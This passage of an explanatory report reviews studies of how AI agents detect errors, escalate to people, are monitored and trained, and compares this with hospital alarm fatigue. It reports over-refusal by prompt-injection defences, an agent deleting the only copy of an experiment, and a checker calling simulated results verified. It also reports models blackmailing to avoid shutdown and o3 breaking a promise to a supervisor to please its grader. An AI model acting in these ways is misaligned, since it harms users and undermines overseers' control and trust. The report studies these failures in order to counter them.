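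None of this explains the security agents directly. Both kinds of agent may have done what their task seemed to call for, writing code in one case and containing attackers in the other, regardless of the evidence. Neither experiment tested this, and Barnes does not settle why Sonnet 4.5 held back more than the others. The set-up may also have encouraged haste. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, and the agents had no way to hand a doubtful case to a human analyst. Rerunning the episodes with that option would show how much of the overreaction comes from its absence.

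## How well agents detect their own errors

The coding agents in ImpasseBench faced faults in their environment. Agents also make their own mistakes, such as editing the wrong file or misreading a result. To correct a mistake, an agent has to notice it, judge whether it will clear up as work continues, and act on that judgement. Agents can be good at one of these skills and poor at another.

### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

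Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment and graded it with the official test. They then compared the grade with what the agent's own checks had concluded:

| Measure | Average across ten agents |
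|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| Checks found an error when the solution was wrong | 61.4% |
| Checks found no error when the solution was right | 90.3% |
| Agent repaired an error it had correctly found | 49.4% |

Solutions were wrong 92.7% of the time when the checks reported an error, but right only 51.5% of the time when they reported none. The second figure is low partly because the tasks were hard. The rates imply that only about three in ten first solutions were correct, so the checks had many wrong solutions to miss. On easier tasks, a check that reported no error would be better evidence that the solution was right.

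Agents do not check tool results reliably in every setting. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave mathematical agents plausible but false tool results. Accuracy was 80% when checking was optional, because the models often skipped it, and 100% when it was mandatory. A harness should therefore run important checks itself.

Agents that notice a mistake don't always recover from it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. On software repairs, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed what they had missed. On general tasks in a computer terminal, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat this contrast as provisional because the samples were small.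 When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Builders may therefore gain more from good tests and clear error messages than from asking agents to reflect more.

### Errors that clear without help

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover from errors when nobody intervenes. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs in which agents used websites, documents and spreadsheets. Two language models proposed labels, and three researchers checked every one. They identified 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents later resolved themselves. In one run, an agent searching for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later, and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

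On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. The order was the same on tasks where all three made errors. GPT-5 recovered from only 32.8% of its errors on web tasks, but because both the tasks and the harness were different, its lower rate is weak evidence about the model itself.

The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. A desktop error starts with about a 55% chance of clearing. Since at least half of the desktop recoveries came within two steps, an error that remains after two steps has at most about a 38% chance of clearing. A harness could therefore let the agent continue for a couple of steps before reconsidering whether to intervene.

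Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some. One unresolved error may be enough to make a task fail. But the comparison does not show that recovery caused the success, because an easy task makes both more likely.

After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time, but some types of error may just be easy to fix. Either way, the harness should count repeated errors, because an error that keeps returning may have a cause that someone should repair.

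### Predicting which errors will clear

Waiting would be safer if the harness could tell which errors will last. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that makes this judgement as soon as an error occurs. It uses the goal and up to five recent steps, and combines a language model's opinion with classifiers trained on past errors and their outcomes. They tested it on 238 errors:

| Model running the agent | Lasting errors that ReCoF caught | ReCoF's warnings that were right |
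|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.9% | 71.1% |

ReCoF improves on simply asking a language model, which caught between 44% and 57% of the lasting errors. But a harness that relied on ReCoF would still miss between a quarter and two fifths of them, and about three in ten of its interventions would interrupt an agent that was going to recover anyway. ReCoF also starts from errors that annotators had already found by looking at the whole run, whereas a live system would first have to detect them. Duan and colleagues did not carry out any interventions, so it is unknown whether help at those moments would have worked.

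These figures don't measure the harm an agent does before it recovers. ReInBench counts an error as recovered once it no longer obstructs the task. If an agent emails a customer's invoice to the wrong address, notices, and sends it to the right one, it has recovered in a step or two, even though a stranger still has the invoice.

An agent can finish its task and still cause serious harm. Rahman and colleagues searched their runs for unsafe actions and found 65, some of them in runs that had passed the final test. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find and completed its task. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. A harness that gives an agent time to recover should therefore block irreversible actions until the error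 is resolved.

### Evidence that agents did not use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on, as when a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

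An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The teams usually retried or made a new plan, but no response fully removed the false belief or wrong data that the error had left behind. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form.

The study has two limitations. A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues do not report checking how often people would agree with it. In the 88 runs where they could compare Claude's choice of first error with human labels, the two were within one step of each other 59% of the time, although the labels were defined slightly differently. The sample also contains only failed runs, so a run in which the team noticed an error and removed it completely would probably have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore shows how runs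 can fail even after an error is detected, but not how often detection works overall.

A harness can remove the bad state by returning the agent to an earlier point. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) rolled each flagged run back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue. This rescued 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for retrying, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. But Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs, because in most of the others the fault lay in the plan or the instructions and would have recurred. Rolling back the agent's memory also doesn't undo actions it has already taken outside the harness, such as sending an email.

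### Detecting a failure and warning of one

A monitor can classify a run after it ends, detect a failure while it is happening, or warn of one before it begins. Only a warning leaves time to prevent the failure. The usual measure of a monitor's quality is AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not measure when the alarm came, so a high value does not show that the monitor can warn of failures before they begin.

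De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, examined a failure with a clear starting point, in which a language model begins to repeat itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. A rule that flagged any response on reaching the limit had an AUROC above 0.99, although by then the loop had used up all the space. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes. They set each probe to raise a false alarm on about 5% of healthy responses:

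| Model | Loops the probe flagged | First alarm before the loop began | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |

*A token is a word or part of a word. The third column covers only the loops that the probe flagged.*

The Mistral probe detected nearly every loop, but usually too late to prevent it. The Llama probe's warnings were less timely on prompts from new sources. It still detected almost every loop, but only 20% of its first alarms came before the loop began.

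These were single responses from small models, but the same distinction applies to agents. In the cold room, an alarm that reliably sounded ten minutes before the vaccines spoiled would score well as a detector but would sound too late for the pharmacist to save them.

A simple warning system for an agent that uses tools checks each action before it takes effect. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a fixed set of rules on 9,930 computer commands. The rules caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. The simplest rules, which check the syntax and the program's name, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. A valid command can still do harm, such as deleting the wrong directory.

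### Faults in the model's own computation

A memory error in the machine that runs a model can damage the model itself by changing one of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight and leaving the damage in place for the whole run. They compared more than 4,300 such runs with about 2,400 normal ones.

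Some faults produced malformed tool calls. Agents still completed the task in 3% to 26% of the affected runs, depending on the model, for example by noticing that the intended change had not occurred and correcting the call. Other faults made the model repeat a single token until it hit its limit, and no agent recovered from that. In a smart-home benchmark, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the average output grew by 51%, almost entirely because of these repetitions. A sudden jump in output length is therefore an easy-to-check sign of this kind of fault.

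A few faults left the agent fluent but wrong, such as one that led it to make an unjustified change to a payment. Another raised the success rate of hidden-instruction attacks from 31% to 43%, while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. Rubey and colleagues chose that fault because it had already let one attack through, and faults on average made little difference to such attacks. Still, the result shows that a model can be damaged even when it performs normally. A self-check offers weak protection because it uses the same damaged weight. Repeating an important decision on another machine would be a more independent check.

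### Self-checks and separate monitors

A builder can ask the agent about its own work or have a separate monitor examine it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared several methods on transcripts from one model, Qwen3.6-27B. The tests covered misbehaviour such as lying, flattery and cheating on coding tasks, so the results may not hold for ordinary mistakes:

| Method | Average AUROC |
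|---|---|
| Ask the agent a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Have a more capable outside model read the transcript | 0.828 |
| Train the agent to be more honest, then ask it | 0.864 |
| Train a separate "observer" role within the same model | 0.907 |

The observer answers questions about the agent in the third person but uses the same weights, so it has access to computations that never appear in the transcript. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored below 0.7, which suggests that this access matters. But when the models reasoned before answering, the advantage largely disappeared and the observer only matched the outside monitor. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports mixed evidence that models have special access to their own workings, and finds that they often fail to use such signals to control what they do.

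Models are also lenient towards their own work, which weakens an ordinary self-check. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate code they had just written. When the code appeared in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model rated the code in the same response in which it wrote it, the AUROC fell to 0.89. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias arose because the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it. A harness can avoid most of the bias by copying the work into a new conversation before asking for a review.

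A fresh conversation does not help if the reviewer relies on the same misleading information. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an AI research assistant at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose tools worked correctly but left important details out of their reports, such as a cap on the number of results. Both the agent and the models checking it accepted wrong conclusions, though the checkers could catch the errors once they had the missing facts. The monitor that believed Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had a similar weakness. Builders should therefore let a monitor query the original source instead of only rereading what the agent read.

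Separate monitors also raise false alarms and miss failures. When Rahman and colleagues asked leading models to judge whether software runs had failed, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about 40% of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%, and a third of its flags were wrong. A small model trained to find mistakes did better. When it chose among several attempts at each terminal task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

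Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and recommends more monitoring where the stakes are high or the actions irreversible. Dubey tested a much cheaper monitor that takes under a millisecond per step and looks for unusual patterns in the agent's activity. It caught every case in which corrupted data had entered the agent's context, while a language-model judge caught 18% of them. The judge did better than the monitor when agents drifted from their goal, so the two are more useful together. For tasks with a checkable total, a check that recalculated the total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs.

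Simple rules can backfire if they treat every tool error as a sign of failure. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that stopped an agent at its second tool error, or if its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. In one trial, the monitor stopped 186 tasks. The agent got 100 of those tasks wrong when it ran without the monitor, but 130 wrong answers would be expected among 186 tasks chosen at random. The monitor may have interrupted agents that were about to recover.

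A monitor's threshold may also suit only the agent it was set for. Dubey calibrated a monitor on healthy runs by a Qwen model and then applied it to a Llama model, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. Recalibrating it on the Llama model's own runs increased its AUROC to 0.885. Builders should therefore recalibrate a monitor whenever they change the agent's model, even if the tools and tasks stay the same.

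## Training agents to respond in proportion

A developer can also train the model itself to interrupt people when the danger justifies it and to keep working otherwise. Training can easily change how often a model escalates, but teaching it when to escalate is harder because it may learn a habit that works in its training cases and fails elsewhere.

### The thresholds that models start with

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the minimum confidence for acting, also measured the confidence thresholds models use when they aren't given one. They tested eight models from four families on decisions with a known outcome, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan. Each model received a summary of past data that included an accuracy figure, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it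 or hand the decision to a person.

Every model escalated less as the accuracy figure rose, but their implicit thresholds, which the researchers defined as the accuracy at which a model escalates half the time, varied widely. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it behaved as if a mistake cost only about twice as much as a person's time. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91%, which implies a ratio of about 11. The thresholds for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, meaning that they would usually escalate even when a prediction was certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. In the cold room, losing the stock costs about 670 times as much as a call, a ratio no model could infer by itself.

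DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). A model's average can hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. Overconfidence also did not always make a model less cautious. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy but was still among the most cautious models. A builder who replaces one model with another should therefore measure the new model's confidence and escalation threshold.

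### Teaching a model the calculation

The simplest remedy is to state the costs in the prompt. The researchers told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which puts the best threshold at 75%, and varied how much the models reasoned before deciding:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B, correct decisions | GPT-5-mini, correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no reasoning, no stated costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
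| Stated costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it had both. With reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations. Each example takes the accuracy figure from the prompt, works out the error rate, multiplies it by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result is above 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a ratio of 20, the result is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate. After training, the model made almost every decision correctly, even on film preferences, which were not in the training data.

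This near-perfect result depended on the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed it, correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic properly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At high cost ratios this did little harm, because any figure in that range leads to escalation. At a ratio of four, the model got only 48% to 68% of decisions right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

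The model had learned a formula that a harness could apply in one line of code, but not the harder skill of judging how likely it was to be right. In the cold room, the harness should work out whether the chance of warming is 18% or 0.05% and either give the model that figure or place the call itself.

### Training an agent to notice what it lacks

An agent often has to discover that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five facts removed or made unclear. In one task, the agent must count the "quick" pit stops in a set of races without being told how short a quick stop is. Most of these gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work, and a simulated colleague supplies the missing fact if the agent asks a specific enough question. On the database tasks,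 four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% when they had all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for the missing ones.

The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that it resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that never asks questions has an Ask-F1 of zero. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps out of five has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

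Trinh and colleagues used this idea to train Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and adjusts towards whatever earns the most reward. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it gained up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks that the researchers had held back. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and the reverse, though by less.

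Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. But every task contained gaps, so it may partly have learned that there is always something to ask. In a task with four gaps, their reward makes a question worthwhile if it has more than about a 15% chance of addressing one. In a task with no gaps, the best an agent could do was ask nothing and earn zero. Testing the trained model on tasks with no gaps would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

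### How safety training can backfire

Training against one danger can make an agent refuse harmless work. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, studied models that developers had trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. They gave the models 97 harmless tasks, such as finding a quarterly report in a folder:

| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
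|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

These failures occurred on the first action, before the agent had read any outside content, so no attack could have caused them. Models with StruQ mostly wrote malformed tool calls, while those with SecAlign mostly refused. One replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for that. The harness treated each refusal as a temporary error and retried, often until the agent ran out of steps. Llama with StruQ usually recovered from a bad first step.

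Li and Zhao blame shortcut learning, in which a model learns surface features that happened to accompany attacks in training, such as certain words, instead of what makes an instruction malicious. On a set of difficult prompts, the original Llama 3 refused 83% of attacks and no harmless text. The version with StruQ refused only 37% of the attacks but 71% of the harmless technical text. The researchers designed these prompts to expose shortcuts, so the average effect is probably smaller. All the models were also small. Meta SecAlign's training barely reduced the number of tasks it completed, which suggests that the damage depends on how developers train the model.

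Models without such defences can also be over-cautious. In Serdar and Mertayak's *SteerBench-Work* (2026), 30 configurations of commercial and open models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorised actions and let through 1.0% of unsafe ones. A score for unsafe actions alone would not show this over-caution.

### Rewards that count both errors

A reward that leaves out one kind of error teaches the agent to ignore that error. If the cold-room agent earns a point for every real warming it reports and loses nothing for a needless call, its best policy is to call at every high reading. If it instead earns a point for every day it disturbs nobody, its best policy is never to call.

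Counting both errors is not enough if the reward gives them the wrong weights. Suppose the agent can check whether T4 has risen and whether T3 is still high after two minutes, and the two checks fail independently. Four policies would then score as follows, with F1 calculated as in HiL-Bench but for calls instead of questions:

| Policy | Correct decisions | F1 | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 99.5% | 0% | $146,000 |
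| Call at every high reading | 0.5% | 1% | $44,000 |
| Call if either check points to warming | 93% | 13% | $3,500 |
| Call only if both checks do | 99.8% | 85% | $17,500 |

An agent trained to maximize accuracy or F1 would learn to call only when both checks agreed. It would miss about one warming in eight and cost the hospital five times as much as the best policy. F1 works well when a false alarm and a missed hazard do similar harm, but a spoiled stock of vaccines is far worse than a needless phone call, so the training penalties should reflect the harm each error does.

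### A fault-injection curriculum

Fault injection means deliberately breaking parts of a test environment. To train the cold-room agent, a developer could build a simulator that knows the true temperature and generates five kinds of episode:

| Episode | What happens in the simulator | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault alone | T3 jumps while the room and T4 stay at 5 °C | Log it and continue |
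| Hazard alone | The room warms, and both healthy sensors rise | Call the pharmacist |
| Fault and hazard together | T3 gives its usual false readings, then the room warms as well | Call, and report both problems |
| A fault that clears | An engineer replaces T3, which later reads high | Stop applying the entry, and call |
| A fault that worsens | False readings rise from two a day to eight | Tell the engineer, and stop relying on the entry |

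The combined episodes matter most because an agent that saw only the first two kinds could learn the shortcut of logging the reading if T3 is on the list of faults and calling if it isn't. It would get every training episode right and then mask the first real warming that occurred while T3 was faulty.

The episodes with a repaired sensor teach the agent to stop tolerating a fault once it has been fixed. When T3 is faulty, a high reading that doesn't match T4's is almost certainly false. A healthy T3 gives a false high reading only once in 1,000 days, so the same high reading, with the same mismatch, has about an even chance of being real. The developer should therefore include pairs of episodes with identical readings but different repair records, so that the agent has to check the record.

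In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained a customer-service agent on a related curriculum. They decided in advance whether retrying could work in each episode, whether the agent had to switch to an equivalent tool, or whether every route would stay blocked and it should escalate. Otherwise, an agent that retried blindly would look skilful whenever a fault happened to clear. The simulator also added random faults, some of them silent, such as out-of-date data.

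The small model Qwen3-4B completed 64.3% of unseen retail tasks without faults and 20.1% when the simulator injected them. Training raised its success rate with faults to 26.4%, while adding a record to the untrained model's prompt raised it to 36.9%. The record listed how often tasks had recovered from each error in each tool, which tools could replace one another, and when to stop. Combining training with the record raised the rate to 40.8% and hardly changed performance without faults. The record was updated automatically using the benchmark's assessment of each finished task, which a deployed agent would often lack. Still, the result suggests that builders should write the list of tolerated faults before training the agent.

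The *Bench2Robust* reward gives no points for correctly escalating an impossible task, because the team feared such a reward would teach the agent to give up early. The final tests left out the impossible episodes, so they don't show whether the agent learned when to stop. Since the impossible episodes can be identified in the simulator, a developer could reward escalation in those and penalise it in the rest.

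Grading also has to allow for what the agent could have known. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that after the same injected fault, later tool calls may reveal the truth in time, too late, or never. If a developer penalises an agent for missing a hazard that left no visible sign, the agent can only learn to raise more alarms about everything. Training should still include silent faults that some permitted check can expose. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) finds that silent faults are the hardest kind for agents, and cites PALADIN, a system that raised recovery from tool errors from about 24% to 90% by training on injected errors.

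### The base-rate trap

In use, only about one high T3 reading in 200 comes from real warming. A curriculum with that mix would teach the agent very slowly, because it would meet a real warming that T4 failed to show only once in about 2,000 readings. It is tempting to make half of the training alarms real, but this changes what the evidence means:

| Share of alarms that are real | Chance of warming if T4 has risen | Chance of warming if T4 stays level |
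|---|---|---|
| Half, in training | 97.8% | 9.3% |
| One in 200, in use | 18% | 0.05% |

In training, even when T4 reads steady, there is a 9.3% chance that the warming is real, far above the 0.15% threshold for calling. If the developer sets the penalties at their real costs, the agent's best policy in training is therefore to call every time without checking T4. In use, calling every time would cost the hospital nearly three times as much as checking T4 first.

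One remedy is to reweight the episodes so that each real warming counts 1/200 as much as each false reading. The developer can get the same effect by changing the penalties. In the balanced set, the penalty for missing a warming should be 670 / 200, or about 3.3, times the penalty for a needless call, rather than 670 times. When T4 stays level, the odds of warming are about 0.1, and 0.1 × 3.3 is less than 1, so the agent learns to log the reading. When T4 has risen, the odds are 45, so it learns to call. The smaller ratio also keeps a few rare episodes from dominating the training.

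But reweighting builds one room's error rate into the model, and that rate no longer applies when an engineer repairs T3 or another hospital uses the agent. Developers can instead state the rate in the agent's context, vary it between episodes, and reward the agent for the response that suits the stated rate. The right response to the same readings then depends on the stated rate, so the agent has to use it.

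*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives some evidence that models can do this. In a toy problem, one of three boxes holds a prize, and the model can either pick a box at once or accept a penalty to look inside one first. A small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it was not given each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 94% when it was. Part of the gain is unsurprising, since nobody can play well without the probabilities. But when the model was given them and could not reason before acting, it followed the best strategy in only 20% of games. As in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, the model needed both the figures and the chance to reason about them.

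In a more realistic task, the model had to read a data file and could only guess its format from the file's name. It could test its guesses first or run its code immediately, and the penalty for each varied. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that always tested first, whatever the penalties. When Ding and colleagues supplied estimated probabilities for each format during training, the model adapted to the penalties, though its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. A developer can run the same check in the cold room by changing only the stated rate and seeing whether the agent's decision changes when it should.

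### Whether the training carries over

No curriculum can include every fault, so its value depends on how the agent behaves in situations that were not in its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined this problem for a different failing, in which models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas, but its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its reasons cut the rate to about 3%.

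Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A very different set of examples worked best, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on these examples matched the best test result with a 28th of the data, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

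For fault tolerance, this suggests adding examples that explain the reasons behind a response. A technician might ask whether to silence a freezer alarm that has gone off falsely all week, and the assistant would explain what the alarm still protects against and what to check first. In related work, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. Neither study tested broken tools or sensors, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

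They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a badly designed reward. A model may learn to produce whatever it thinks the grader, the process that scores its work, will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader preferred. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it:

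| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when they said it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so by late in training the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The models were unfinished, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

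A cold-room agent with this tendency might call the pharmacist at the right times throughout training, because the grader penalised missed warmings. It might then stop calling if a line in its instructions suggested that the hospital now judged it by its number of calls. More training episodes would not necessarily help. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns the same reward as one that pursues what its developers intended, so training cannot distinguish them.

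A developer can narrow the gap between pleasing the grader and protecting the vaccines by grading the agent on the vaccines' simulated temperature and the number of needless calls, rather than on how convincing its explanation sounds. The same actions would then usually achieve both goals. The developer still could not be sure which goal the agent had learned to pursue, so the harness should keep its fixed limits and its deadline for calling, however well the agent does in training.

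## Escalating without exhausting the people who respond

A call from the cold-room agent saves the vaccines only if the pharmacist answers it, and people may answer less readily after many needless calls. Hospitals have worried about this effect, called alarm fatigue, for decades because their patient monitors sound so many false alarms.

### Alarms in intensive care

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms for 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

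Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems, comparing each with the patient's other signals. They judged 88.8% to be false:

| Alarm | Number examined | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, abnormal rhythm) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
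| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow, abnormal rhythm) | 1,260 | 96.7% |

Even true alarms often needed no action. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening.

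A few patients caused many of the alarms. One accounted for 45% of the alarms examined, because the monitor missed heartbeats that were weak in some of its leads but clear in another. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, so were about 80% of the rest. Another patient's heart rate hovered just above the alarm limit of 130, and nobody raised the limit, so the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. People who run agents should likewise look first for the few faults that cause most of the escalations.

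### Whether frequent alarms slow people down

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. They measured how long a nurse took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no staff were in the room. They then compared this time with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action:

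| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care: modelled time | Intensive care: observed median | Ward: modelled time | Ward: observed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min |

The modelled times rise steadily, but the ward's observed median was lowest in the noisiest group. The delay there came from the slowest responses. Nurses took nearly an hour or longer to answer the slowest quarter of alarms in that group, compared with 18 minutes or longer in the quietest. The noisiest groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the researchers could not adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were.

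A later video study by the same group adjusted for several such factors at once. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the study found no effect of alarms in the previous two hours on nurses' response time.

In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found that extra alarms delayed staff in three Swedish emergency departments mainly when the alarm was low-severity. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. The researchers estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the first figure and about 21 seconds to the second. They did not measure whether staff then treated the patient correctly.

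Findings on weather warnings are also mixed. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) summarises two studies of the American public. One surveyed 4,162 people in the south-east and concluded that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated. The other found that a county's false-alarm rate predicted how people responded, but not how many false alarms they thought they had received. If the same is true of agents' warnings, asking people whether they still trust the warnings is a poor substitute for measuring how they respond.

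In their review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found no common definition of alarm fatigue and called the phenomenon underexplored. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect that needless alarms will slow some responses, but it gives no figure that a builder could apply to another workplace.

### Why people respond less

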